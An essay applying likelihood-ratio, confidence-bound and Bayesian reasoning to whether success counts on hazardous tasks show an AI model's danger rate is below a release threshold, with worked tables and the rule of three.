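Critics doubt that a given likelihood ratio means the same strength of evidence in every problem. Hacking came to reject the law, and *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* quotes an example he gave in 1972. An army captures an enemy tank at random and finds the serial number 2176, knowing that the numbers start at 1. On the likelihood account, the best-supported total is exactly 2,176 tanks. The likelihood ratio favoring that total over 3,000 is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.4. One could easily devise a problem about measurement error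 with the same ratio, but Hacking was not inclined to say that the support was the same in both cases.

The probability of misleading evidence gives his intuition some support. If the enemy made 3,000 tanks, the chance of capturing one numbered 2176 or lower is 73%, and every such capture would favour a total of 2,176 over 3,000 by a ratio of 1.4. With normal measurements, a misleading ratio of 1.4 or more occurs at most 21% of the time. The gap persists at Royall's benchmark ratio of 8. If there are 2,176 tanks, one capture in eight will favour a total of 272 by that ratio, so the probability of misleading evidence reaches the 1/*k* bound. With normal measurements, it is at most about 2%.

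Royall could reply that how often a ratio misleads matters when planning a test, but that once the data are in, a ratio of 8 is as strong as the evidence from drawing three white balls, whatever test produced it. The statistician Allan Birnbaum, an early supporter of the likelihood approach, abandoned it because he concluded that it offered no useful way to assess or control the probability of misinterpreting data. It is sensible for a developer to report both the ratio, which describes the result, and the probability of misleading evidence, which shows how easily the test could have produced that result from a dangerous model.

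### The ratio for 4 successes in 200

With the danger threshold at 5% and a safe alternative of 2%, the ratio for 4 successes and 196 failures is

(0.02/0.05)⁴ × (0.98/0.95)¹⁹⁶ = 0.0256 × 443 ≈ 11.3

The number of ways to choose which attempts succeed is the same for both rates, so it cancels. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.4, and each failure multiplies it by about 1.03. One success therefore offsets roughly 29 failures.

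A ratio of 11.3 lies between Royall's two benchmarks. It is equivalent to drawing about three and a half white balls in a row, so the data are moderately strong evidence for 2% over 5%. Slightly different counts would have given quite different ratios.

| Successes in 200 | Probability if the rate is 2% | Probability if the rate is 5% | Ratio, 2% against 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.146 | 0.0019 | 75 |
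| 3 | 0.196 | 0.0067 | 29 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.0174 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 0.158 | 0.0359 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 0.105 | 0.0614 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.059 | 0.0896 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.10 |

A ratio of at least 8 requires four successes or fewer. If the true rate is 5%, the probability of this is 0.026, far below the general bound of 0.125. A ratio of at least 32 requires two successes or fewer, which has probability 0.0023 at the same true rate, compared with a bound of 0.031.

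The 0.026 is also the rate at which the upper-bound rule wrongly passes a model at the threshold. With this safe alternative and this number of attempts, a developer who requires a ratio of 8 for 2% over 5% will pass the same counts as one who requires a 95% upper bound below 5%. A developer who requires a ratio of 32 will hold the model back, because even three successes would be too many.

Counts of five to eight successes give weak evidence. A model with a true rate of 2% produces a count in that range in about 35% of tests, and a model with a rate of 5% in about 30%. On Royall's account, the evaluator should then report that the test did not distinguish the two rates. The upper-bound rule would fail the model on any of these counts, even though five or six successes slightly favour 2%.

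Running more attempts makes both weak and misleading evidence rarer. With 400 attempts, a model with a 2% rate produces weak evidence in about 17% of tests, and a model with a 5% rate produces a misleading ratio of 8 or more in less than 1%. Under the upper-bound rule, the extra attempts mainly reduce wrongful fails.

### Likelihood intervals

A single likelihood ratio compares only two of the possible rates. In the discussion under Mayo's post, Michael Lew, who defends likelihood methods, observes that Royall and other likelihood statisticians fill their books with graphs of the whole likelihood function and rarely consider only one pair of hypotheses. A developer can draw such a graph by calculating the likelihood of every rate from 0 to 100% given the observed count.

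For 4 successes in 200 attempts, the likelihood curve peaks at 2%, the measured rate. A likelihood interval contains every rate whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the peak. With a fraction of 1/8, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 4.7%. The data favour 2% over any rate outside this interval by a likelihood ratio of more than 8. With a fraction of 1/32, the interval widens to about 0.4% to 5.8%.

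The danger threshold lies outside the 1/8 interval but inside the 1/32 interval, because the likelihood of 5% is 1/11.3 of the peak, as calculated above. A developer who reports that the data "exclude" the threshold should say which interval it used, since readers may assume the stricter 1/32 interval.

These intervals resemble two-sided confidence intervals. In large samples, the 1/8 interval nearly matches a confidence interval of about 96%, and the 1/32 interval one of about 99%. But a likelihood interval is defined by how probable each rate makes the observed result, not by long-run coverage, so a developer can't infer from it alone how often such intervals would wrongly exclude the threshold.

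### A good test that picks the worse-supported rate

In the running example, the confidence bound and the likelihood ratio agree. Royall gives a case in which they disagree sharply. An experimenter runs 30 independent trials and knows that the success rate is either 1/4 or 3/4. A conventional test assumes the rate is 1/4 and rejects that in favor of 3/4 only if there are enough successes. The cut-off is set so that the test wrongly rejects a true rate of 1/4 about 5% of the time.

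*On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) derives the test that, for a given rate of this error, makes the opposite error least often. For two simple hypotheses, the test is to switch whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, chosen to give the desired error rate. For 30 trials, this means choosing 3/4 after 12 or more successes. This is an excellent test by the usual standards, because the experimenter will wrongly choose 3/4 with probability 0.051 if the true rate is 1/4, and will wrongly choose 1/4 about once in 100,000 experiments if the true rate is 3/4.

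Suppose he gets 12 successes and 18 failures. Under the test, he chooses 3/4. But each success favours 3/4 by a factor of 3, and each failure favours 1/4 by the same factor. The 12 successes cancel 12 of the failures, and the remaining six failures favour 1/4 by 3⁶, or 729 to 1. His choice might seem wrong even to someone who has never heard of the Law of Likelihood, since the measured rate of 40% is closer to 25% than to 75%. With 15 successes, the likelihood ratio would be 1, favouring neither value, and he would still choose 3/4 under the test.

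The same thing happens in hazardous-task tests if the number of attempts grows while the permitted error stays at 5%. Under the upper-bound rule, the highest passing count favours a 2% success rate over a 5% one by a factor of 11.3 with 200 attempts, but by only 2.9 with 400. With 1,000 attempts, a model can pass with 38 successes, which favours 5% over 2% by a factor of about 136.

A developer could fairly answer that by passing the model it claimed only that the rate is below 5%, not that it is 2%. The 38 successes in 1,000 fit a rate of 3.8% better than they fit 5%. This answer isn't available in Royall's 30-trial example, which allows only two rates. His example is therefore a stronger objection to tests between two fixed rates than to the upper-bound rule, which covers a range of rates. It still shows that, in either setting, a result can pass at the 5% level without being strong evidence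 for the safe rate the developer had in mind.

### The Neyman-Pearson reply

Defenders of the test can say that Royall criticises it for not measuring evidence, which it was never meant to do. Neyman and Pearson wrote that they were looking for "rules to govern our behaviour" which would ensure that, over many uses, "we shall not be too often wrong". They said that such a rule does not show whether a hypothesis is true in a particular case. The experimenter who chooses 3/4 after 12 successes has followed a rule with known error rates. The rule answers Royall's question about what to do, but following it does not commit the experimenter to the claim that these 12 successes are evidence for 3/4.

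They also did not require an error rate of 5%. They compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many of a court's judges must vote to convict. The right number depends on whether convicting an innocent man is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and they left that balance to the investigator. With 30 trials, moving the cut-off from 12 successes to 16 would cut the first error from 5.1% to 0.08% and raise the other only to 0.27%. Few people would refuse that exchange, and the investigator would then never choose the rate with the lower likelihood. Much of the absurdity in Royall's example comes from holding one error at 5% in an experiment informative enough to make both errors tiny.

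This reply defends the theory better than it defends common practice. Researchers routinely set the significance level at 5% and describe a rejection as evidence, and Royall's example shows that this description can be wrong. A developer can rely on the reply to claim that its rule clears a model at the danger threshold in no more than 5% of tests. If the developer also claims that the result is strong evidence of safety, that claim is about this particular count, and the developer needs a measure of evidence to support it.

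Mayo thinks the reply concedes too much. In *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (2018) she argues that people quote the passage about rules of behaviour without its context. Neyman and Pearson were discussing a dispute between two French mathematicians, Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel, about whether stars such as the Pleiades could be grouped so closely by chance. An astronomer who searches any arrangement of stars will find some feature that looks improbable. Borel answered that the feature should be specified before looking, and Neyman later named Borel's remarks as an inspiration for the theory. On Mayo's reading, fixing the test in advance prevents a bad inference in the case at hand as well as too many errors in the long run.

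The early papers give her some support, because they allow for judgement and doubt, for which mechanical rules for behaviour leave little room. Neyman and Pearson (1928) wrote that tests "give no final verdict" but help the user reach one, alongside less precise considerations that he can rarely quantify. Even in 1933 they allowed that an investigator might accept or reject a hypothesis with varying degrees of confidence, or remain in doubt.

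By Mayo's standard of severity, the 12 successes support a true rate somewhat higher than 1/4, but not one as high as 3/4. That reading is reasonable if intermediate rates are possible, because 12 successes in 30 trials suggest a rate of around 40%. But if the rate must be either 1/4 or 3/4, as Royall stipulates, the only rate higher than 1/4 is 3/4, and the data favor 1/4 over 3/4 by a likelihood ratio of 729 to 1.

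## How the choice of alternative changes the verdict

With 4 successes in 200 attempts, the data favour a true rate of 2% over one of 5% by a ratio of 11.3. The developer chose 2% as the safe alternative, and no other choice would have given a higher ratio, because 2% is also the measured rate. The table gives the ratio for other safe alternatives, with the data and the danger threshold unchanged. The last two columns give the highest number of successes in 200 attempts at which the ratio would still reach Royall's benchmarks of 8 and 32.

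| Safe alternative | Ratio against 5%, for 4 successes | Most successes for a ratio of 8 | Most successes for a ratio of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 | 0 | Impossible |
| 3% | 7.7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2% | 11.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1% | 5.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 0.87 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1/327 | 2 | 1 |

Four successes favour the safe alternative by a ratio of at least 8 only if that alternative is between about 1.3% and 2.9%. If it is below about 0.5%, the same data favour the danger threshold of 5%. If a developer chooses 0.1%, the data favour the threshold by 327 to 1, much stronger evidence than the ratio of 11.3 in favour of the safe alternative. The upper confidence bound is 4.5% whatever the alternative, so the model passes in every row under the upper-bound rule.

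The ratio rises and then falls because failures raise it and successes lower it. With 4% as the alternative, each success multiplies the ratio by 0.8 and each failure multiplies it by 1.01, so 200 attempts hardly distinguish the two rates. With an alternative of 0.1%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 1.05, and the 196 failures together raise it about 19,100-fold. But each success divides it by 50, so the four successes together divide it by 6.25 million.

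The importance of the likelihood ratio of 327 depends on which success rates are possible. Suppose a model either knows a working method and succeeds in about 5% of attempts, or knows none and is marked successful only when the automatic grader makes a mistake, about once in 1,000 attempts. Four successes would then be strong evidence that the model knows the method, and an upper bound of 4.5% would be poor grounds for releasing it. If the rate could be anything, the ratio does not show that the model is dangerous, because comparing 0.1% with 5% leaves out rates near 2%, which explain four successes better than either.

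### Both rules set a cut-off

For a fixed number of attempts, the two methods differ less than they appear to in the table. Whatever safe alternative the developer names, replacing a failure with a success lowers the ratio. A developer who requires a ratio of at least 8 therefore passes the model only if its number of successes is at or below some cut-off. The upper-bound rule works the same way, with a cut-off of four successes.

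The choice of alternative therefore sets the cut-off, and with it the error rate. A developer who requires a likelihood ratio of at least 8 for 1% over 5% passes a model with up to three successes. Requiring the 99% upper confidence bound, rather than the 95% one, to be below 5% gives the same cut-off. Under either rule, a model whose true success rate is 5% would wrongly pass in 0.9% of tests. If the alternative is 0.1% instead of 1%, the cut-off falls to two successes and the error rate to 0.23%.

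With an alternative of 4%, the developer can pass the model only if it never succeeds in 200 attempts. A model with a true rate of 4% would do that in only about one test in 3,500, even though the developer itself named 4% as safe. This happens because 200 attempts are too few to distinguish 4% from 5%. Royall would simply report weak evidence, but a developer with a release date has to treat it as either a pass or a fail.

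In this example, a developer gains nothing over the upper-bound rule by naming whichever alternative makes its model look best. With five successes, the most favorable alternative is 2.5%, which gives a ratio of only 4.95. No single alternative lets a model with more than four successes reach 8, so the wrongful-pass rate at the threshold cannot exceed 2.6%. The choice mostly affects how many safe models the developer holds back. Someone using confidence bounds also faces that question, but only when planning the test and calculating its power.

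### The largest ratio a bare pass can give

The upper-bound rule can be the more lenient of the two when there are more attempts. Kager and Meester (2024), in *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities*, worked out the highest ratio that any alternative can reach for a given tail probability. They measure how far the count lies from the number expected under the tested rate, in standard deviations, and call this distance *u*. In a large sample, the best-fitting alternative beats the tested rate by a ratio of about

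exp(u²/2)

A one-sided tail probability of 5% corresponds to a *u* of 1.645 and a maximum ratio of 3.9. The maximum is 6.8 for a two-sided probability of 5%, and only about 15 even for a one-sided probability of 1%.

The formula is a rough approximation at low rates, where the binomial distribution is skewed. For 4 successes in 200 attempts, it gives 6.7, while the true maximum is 11.3. The approximation improves with more attempts. At the highest number of successes that passes the upper-bound rule, the maximum ratio is 11.3 with 200 attempts, 7.1 with 400 and 5.2 with 1,000, and it falls further towards 3.9 as attempts increase.

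With 38 successes in 1,000, the likelihood ratio for any rate below 5% against 5% itself is at most 5.2, which is weak evidence by Royall's benchmarks. This weakens the defence that a developer who passes the model is claiming only that the rate is below 5%, not that it is 2%.

### Ranges that the law cannot rank

The developer wants to compare two ranges, "below 5%" and "5% or higher", but Royall thinks that the Law of Likelihood cannot provide a ratio for them. His example is the medical trial in which a new treatment succeeded in 9 of 17 patients, when the old treatment's success rate was about 0.2. A standard test rejects "at most 0.2" in favour of "above 0.2" at any significance level greater than 0.003. Researchers conventionally call that very strong evidence for the higher range.

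But the higher range includes 0.9, and 9 successes in 17 fit 0.9 badly. The ratio for 0.2 over 0.9 is

(0.2/0.9)⁹ × (0.8/0.1)⁸ ≈ 22

The data therefore support one rate in the rejected range over one rate in the favoured range by 22 to 1, and Royall concludes that under the law of likelihood the result cannot be called strong evidence for the higher range. He would say instead that the data are weak evidence for 0.8 over 0.2, with a ratio of 4, and at least moderately strong evidence for 0.5 over any rate above 0.8. The hazardous-task test has the same structure, since its data support 5% over 0.1% by 327 to 1. On Royall's account, four successes in 200 are not evidence for "below 5%" over "5% or higher", although they support many rates below 5% over every rate of 5% or higher.

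In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, Mayo calls this an idiosyncratic reading of the inference that a rate is above 0.2. Royall takes the inference to require that every rate above 0.2 be better supported than every rate at or below 0.2. A significance tester claims only that the rate exceeds 0.2 by some amount. Mayo is right about the ordinary meaning of the words, because a developer who says that a rate is below 5% has not said that it might well be 0.1%.

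Still, Royall had a reason to refuse. "Below 5%" does not give four successes a definite probability until someone says how to combine the rates below 5%. Statisticians have proposed several ways to do that, and they give very different numbers.

### Comparing the best-fitting rates

One proposal is to let the best-fitting rate stand for each range. Bickel (2012), in *The Strength of Statistical Evidence for Composite Hypotheses*, derives the measure from the law of likelihood and from inference to the best explanation, the idea that evidence supports whichever hypothesis explains it best. Statisticians call the result the generalised likelihood ratio. For two ranges it is

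(highest likelihood of any safe rate) / (highest likelihood of any dangerous rate)

In the running example, the best-fitting safe rate is 2% and the best-fitting dangerous rate is 5% itself, so the ratio is again 11.3. For 9 successes in 17, the ratio is 91 in favour of a rate above 20%.

Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, reaches the same measure starting from two axioms. The first is that the evidence supports one range of rates over another if even the worst-fitting rate in the first range fits better than the best-fitting rate in the second. The second is that if the evidence supports a hypothesis over a rival, it also supports anything that hypothesis implies over the same rival. Four successes in 200 are more probable at a rate of 2% than at any rate of 5% or higher, so by the first axiom they support "exactly 2%" over "5% or higher". Because "exactly 2%"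 implies "below 5%", they also support "below 5%" over "5% or higher" by the second axiom. The axioms determine only which hypothesis the evidence favors. Zhang adds the ratio as a natural measure of the strength of the evidence, and says that it does not follow from the axioms.

The measure removes most of the sensitivity shown in the table. A developer gets 11.3 whether it defines the safe range as below 5%, below 4% or below 3%, because each range includes 2%. In the 2010 preprint of his paper, Bickel gives this as an advantage of imprecise hypotheses. He also reports that replacing a simple hypothesis with an interval makes misleading evidence substantially rarer, even in small samples.

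According to Zhang, Royall bases his objection on Bayes's theorem. How much the data change the odds between two ranges depends on how someone spreads belief within each range. If all the belief in safety rests on a success rate of 2% and all the belief in danger on 5%, four successes shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 11.3. If the belief in safety rests on 0.1% instead, the same four successes shift the odds towards danger by a factor of 327, so no single number can describe both shifts. Zhang replies that this shows only how subjective the Bayesian approach is.

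Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, gives a more technical defence of using the ratio of best-fitting values. He wants a measure of support that equals the shift in odds under some prior and never gives a claim more support than a weaker claim that follows from it. He proves that only this ratio meets both conditions. The proof uses a prior that puts all its weight on the best-fitting rate in each range. Nobody could have honestly held that prior before the test, because the best-fitting rates depend on the test data. The theorem shows that the measure is consistent, but not that any particular person should shift their odds by a factor of 11.3.

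The biostatistician Jeffrey Blume objects that there is no unique way to assign a likelihood to a range. One could use the highest likelihood in the range, the lowest or an average. He would publish a graph of the likelihood function without summarising it further. Zhang replies that a lack of uniqueness is common in statistics, and he rejects using the lowest likelihood because it can yield infinitely strong evidence against a hypothesis that is trivially true. He also points out that people running clinical trials must decide whether the evidence supports one stated hypothesis over another, which a graph does not settle. A developer deciding whether to release a model has the same problem.

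These ratios have a practical defect, which is that multiplying the ratios from separate batches of data does not give the ratio for the pooled data. *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm*, a 2015 paper, calls this the greatest problem with the measure, because it prevents researchers from combining evidence from several sources. Suppose the developer ran its 200 attempts in two batches of 100, with one success in the first and three in the second. The best-fitting ratios are 11.9 and 1.6, and their product is 19, but the pooled data give 11.3. They differ because the best-fitting safe rate is 1% in the first batch and 3% in the second, and no single model has both rates. If the alternative is fixed at 2%, the ratios are 8.7 and 1.3, and their product matches the pooled 11.3.

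*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) compares measures of evidence against 21 criteria proposed by different schools of statistics. It finds that the ratio of best-fitting values handles ranges and is logically coherent, but only partly controls error rates and does not accumulate properly across experiments. These two weaknesses matter little for a developer that plans one test and will report the pooled count. They matter more when several organisations each test the model and want to combine their results.

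### Averaging over each range

A Bayesian would average the likelihood over each range, weighting each rate by how probable it seemed before seeing the data. The ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor, which is how much the data multiply the odds of one range against the other. If the developer gives every rate from 0 to 100% equal weight, the average likelihood is about 0.097 over the rates below 5% and 0.00013 over the rest. The Bayes factor is about 724 in favour of "below 5%".

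Almost all of that apparent strength comes from the upper range. Equal weights put most of the probability on rates such as 30% or 70%, which four successes in 200 practically rule out, and hardly any on rates just above 5%, which are the difficult cases. If the developer instead assumes that a dangerous model would have a rate between 5% and 10%, the Bayes factor falls from 724 to 38, even though the data and the threshold are the same.

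Kager and Meester connect this second kind of comparison to the confidence method. In a large sample, if the two ranges are strips of equal width on either side of the tested rate, the ratio of their average likelihoods is about (1 − t)/t, where *t* is the one-sided tail probability. For four successes, *t* is 0.026, which gives a ratio of 37, close to the exact 38. A tail probability can therefore be converted into a likelihood ratio, but that ratio compares two ranges and does not include the threshold as a separate hypothesis.

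The averages also cause problems when a developer uses them as a pass rule. The next table shows what happens under each way of comparing safe and dangerous rates if the developer requires a ratio of 8.

| Comparison | Ratio for 4 successes | Most successes that pass | Chance that a model at 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting rate in each range | 11.3 | 4 | 2.6% |
| Even averages, danger from 5% to 100% | 724 | 11 | 70% |
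| Even averages, danger from 5% to 10% | 38 | 5 | 6.2% |
| Even average of safe rates against 5% alone | 5.6 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 2% against 5% | 11.3 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 1% against 5% | 5.2 | 3 | 0.9% |

If the prior gives equal weight to every success rate from 0 to 100%, a model could succeed 11 times in 200, a measured rate of 5.5%, and still get a Bayes factor of 8.4 in favour of a true rate below 5%. Chugg and colleagues explain why Royall's bound on misleading evidence gives no protection here. When the dangerous hypothesis covers a range of rates, the bound generally holds only on average over the prior on that range, not for each rate within it. A true rate of exactly 5% contributes little to that average, even though it is the hardest case for the test.

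The fourth row avoids this by averaging only the safe rates and comparing them with the threshold. The bound then applies to a model at 5% and to any more dangerous model, because low counts become rarer as the rate rises. The developer still has to justify the weights, because spreading them evenly below 1% instead of below 5% would reduce the ratio from 5.6 to 1.5.

Bayes factors for ranges can also illogically give a broad claim less support than a narrower claim it includes, which ratios of best-fitting values cannot do. With equal weights, the factor for "below 5%" is 724, but the factor for "below 5% or above 50%" is only 31, even though the second claim is true whenever the first is. The second factor is lower because the alternative no longer includes rates above 50%, which fit the data very poorly. Few developers will test such a claim, but the example shows that a hypothesis can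 get a high Bayes factor partly because the alternative is implausible.

### Rivals built after the data

The simplest remedy, which Royall himself uses, is to name one safe rate and compare it with the threshold. The law of likelihood gives the same ratio whether the developer names that rate before or after the test. Mayo considers this the law's worst defect, and she bases her argument on one of Royall's examples.

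Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turns over the top one, an ace of diamonds. The probability of that card is 1/52 with a normal deck and 1 with a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. The observation therefore favours the trick deck by a ratio of 52, above Royall's benchmark for strong evidence. Any other card would favour a trick deck of 52 copies of that card by the same ratio.

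Royall admits that this seems unfair but defends it. He thinks anyone disturbed by the result has confused evidence with belief. The card is strong evidence for the aces-of-diamonds deck over a normal deck, but such decks are so rare that the observer should still believe this one is normal. He also notes that evidence for the aces-of-diamonds deck over the normal deck is not evidence against the normal deck taken alone.

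Mayo (2014), in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, answers that prior beliefs are the wrong tool. If the deck is normal, the probability of finding strong evidence for some trick deck is 1, and a method that is certain to mislead has not tested anything. She also objects that appealing to belief cannot distinguish a hypothesis announced in advance from the same hypothesis tailored to the results, since both have the same prior, and that it relies on self-criticism from the person most likely to be attached to the conclusion. People often find their own after-the-fact explanations entirely convincing. Mayo (2025) connects the point to the wider crisis over unreliable findings, in which flexible methods make it easy to find an impressive but spurious effect.

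The example is persuasive partly because it uses the best-fitting alternative. Averaging over the possible alternatives, unlike taking the maximum, penalizes a hypothesis for its flexibility. If an observer suspects a trick deck but doesn't know which card fills it, she can give each of the 52 possibilities equal weight. Only one of them gives the ace of diamonds any probability, so the average is 1/52, the same as for a normal deck, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A single draw is then no evidence about whether the deck is a trick, but drawing the ace of diamonds again after replacing it and reshuffling would be evidence that it is.

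Choosing 2% after seeing four successes does much less damage than the trick-deck theorist's choice, because a model with one constant rate leaves little room for tailoring. If the true rate is 5%, the best-fitting safe rate reaches a likelihood ratio of 8 against it only when the count is four or lower. That happens in 2.6% of tests, the same as when the developer fixes 2% beforehand. In large samples the figure is about 2.1%, well below Royall's general limit of one in eight.

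Analysts have much more room to tailor a hypothesis to the data when it can be more elaborate. For example, a hypothesis could say that the four attempts that succeeded were bound to succeed and the other 196 were bound to fail. It gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio favors it over a constant 5% success rate by about 3.7 billion to 1. In the comments on Mayo's post, Michael Lew objects that the law applies only to hypotheses within the same statistical model, and that a separate parameter for every attempt makes a different model. Another commenter asks what prevents anyone from enlarging the model to include both. Lew replies that an enlarged model leaves no sensible comparison to make. His restriction blocks the absurd result only if the analyst chooses the model before seeing the data, which concedes part of Mayo's case.

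A developer is more likely to go wrong by choosing which results to report. Suppose the 200 attempts cover four kinds of task, with 50 attempts at each, and the true success rate is 5% for all of them. The chance of seeing no successes on at least one kind is about 27%. For that kind, the likelihood ratio is 13 to 1 in favour of a rate of zero over 5%, and the developer could announce what looks like strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Bickel mentions clinical examples in which Korn and Freidlin found likelihood ratios misleading in the same way because researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for them.

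A likelihoodist can reply that the ratio of 13 is correct for that kind of task and that the developer was wrong to hide the other three. If the developer reported all four, a reader would see that the model succeeded elsewhere. This is a fair answer as long as the developer reports everything, but a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell whether it has, and the law of likelihood does not require it to say how many comparisons it made. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger, whose conference talk prompted Mayo's post, accepts the law but thinks problems like the trick deck show that likelihoods alone cannot tell people what to commit themselves to.

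### Where a safe alternative could come from

To fix an alternative before testing, the developer needs a reason for the number. Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they increase the dose of a new drug, count patients with serious side effects, and ask whether the true rate exceeds a target. One widely used design conventionally compares the target with rates 0.6 and 1.4 times as high. Zhang (2023), in *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology*, accepts that such fixed points can give a trial good error rates, but objects that they may not correspond to any real scientific question. For a threshold of 5%, the lower multiple gives a safe alternative of 3%. Four successes then yield a ratio of 7.7, just short of 8, so the verdict would depend on a convention borrowed from another field.

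A rate measured on an earlier model is a better choice of alternative. If the developer has already released a model with a rate of about 2% under the same test conditions, and still considers that release acceptable, then 2% is the rate of a model it would not want to hold back. The comparison with 5% then has practical meaning, because it indicates whether the new model looks more like the one already released or like one at the danger threshold. The case for using 2% is weaker if nobody would have noticed harm from the earlier release, or if that model had safeguards that the new one will lack.

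The earlier model's success rate is itself an estimate. If that model succeeded 8 times in 400 attempts, the estimate is 2%, but a two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. Four successes in the new test give a ratio of 4.1 if the alternative is 0.9%, and 3.5 if it is 3.9%. A developer who quotes only the ratio of 11.3 for 2% treats a rough estimate as exact. The developer could instead average over the possible rates, weighting each by how well it fits the earlier 8 in 400, which gives a ratio of 9.2. The new data cannot influence these weights because they come from an earlier test, so if the new model's true rate is 5%, the chance of a ratio of 8 or more is still at most one in eight.

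The safe alternative can also rise gradually if a developer uses each release as the standard for the next. If successive models have rates of 2%, 3% and 4%, each looks much like its predecessor, but the accepted rate becomes harder to distinguish from the 5% danger threshold. When the measured rate equals the safe alternative, reaching a likelihood ratio of 8 against the threshold takes about 170 attempts at 2%, 430 at 3% and 1,850 at 4%. A developer that keeps the old number of attempts will get weaker evidence with each release, even if every model is below the threshold.

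A developer can limit disputes over its choice of alternative by publishing the number of attempts and successes. An outside reader who thinks 1% is the right comparison can then calculate a likelihood ratio of 5.2 instead of 11.3. The choice does more harm when the developer publishes only the ratio or only the verdict.

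## What a result with no successes shows about rare dangers

If the model in the running example had succeeded in none of its 200 attempts, its measured rate would be zero. Its true rate might well be higher, since a model with a true rate of 1% would produce no successes in about 13% of such tests. A developer with a 5% threshold can accept that, but some dangers matter at far lower rates because people will use a released model so many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output comes to about one such output a day at a million queries a day.

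### The rule of three

The exact upper bound is easy to calculate for zero successes. No lower count exists, so the binomial sum has only one term, the probability that every attempt fails. The bound is the rate *p* at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 200 attempts, the bound is 1.49%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives 1.5% for 200 attempts.

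For a 5% threshold, the exact formula requires at least 59 attempts with no success, because the bound is 5.03% after 58 such attempts and 4.95% after 59. The rule of three is rough when there are very few attempts, but it errs on the cautious side. After eight attempts with no success, it gives a bound of 37.5%, while the exact bound is 31%.

Tests that small are common. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents do while carrying out business tasks, ran many of its tasks eight times per model. When none of the eight runs caused damage, it reports a two-sided 95% interval of 0 to 36.9% for the damage rate and the status "no damage observed". Eight runs can't support a much stronger conclusion.

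The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a small, undefended company network. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and the upper bound on the true rate after ten failures is 26%. So some model may already be able to solve a range that no model has solved in ten attempts.

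Surgeons have made the same mistake with new operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published reports on keyhole surgery, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Under the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on how many patients each report covered. They thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such report.

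### Where the two methods meet

If a model has no successes in n attempts, the data have a probability of 1 under a true success rate of zero and 0.95ⁿ under the 5% danger threshold, so the likelihood ratio for zero over the threshold is 1/0.95ⁿ. The model passes under the upper-bound rule when 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is exactly when this ratio is at least 20. After 59 attempts with no successes, the tail probability is 0.0485 and the ratio is its reciprocal, 20.6. Royall's objection that error rates include counts nobody observed doesn't apply here, because the count can't be lower than zero.

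Misleading evidence is also as common here as Royall's bound allows. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% has a 1/20.6 probability of producing 59 clean attempts, which would give a ratio of 20.6 in favour of the wrong hypothesis.

The safe alternative still affects the strength of the evidence.

| Safe alternative | Ratio against 5%, no successes in 59 | Ratio against 5%, no successes in 200 |
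|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 28,500 |
| 0.1% | 19.4 | 23,400 |
| 1% | 11.4 | 3,820 |
| 2% | 6.3 | 502 |
| 3% | 3.4 | 65 |
| 4% | 1.9 | 8.1 |

Every ratio in the table is above 1 because a failed attempt is always more probable at a lower rate. Choosing an alternative just below the threshold can make the evidence look weak, but no lower alternative can make it favor the threshold. By contrast, four successes in 200 favored the threshold over an alternative of 0.1% by 327 to 1.

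### Why the bound makes a poor estimate

The upper bound is the highest plausible rate, so a developer who treats it as a best guess will usually overstate the danger. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. None of the first 167 patients given the new agent had a serious reaction, while the old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse.

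A Bayesian analysis could start from a prior based on the old agent, with an average rate of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After 167 clean cases, the average falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.11%. This conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Priors meant to express ignorance don't solve the problem because they give different results. A prior that weights every rate equally gives a 95% limit of 1.8%, close to that from the rule of three, while other common priors push the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

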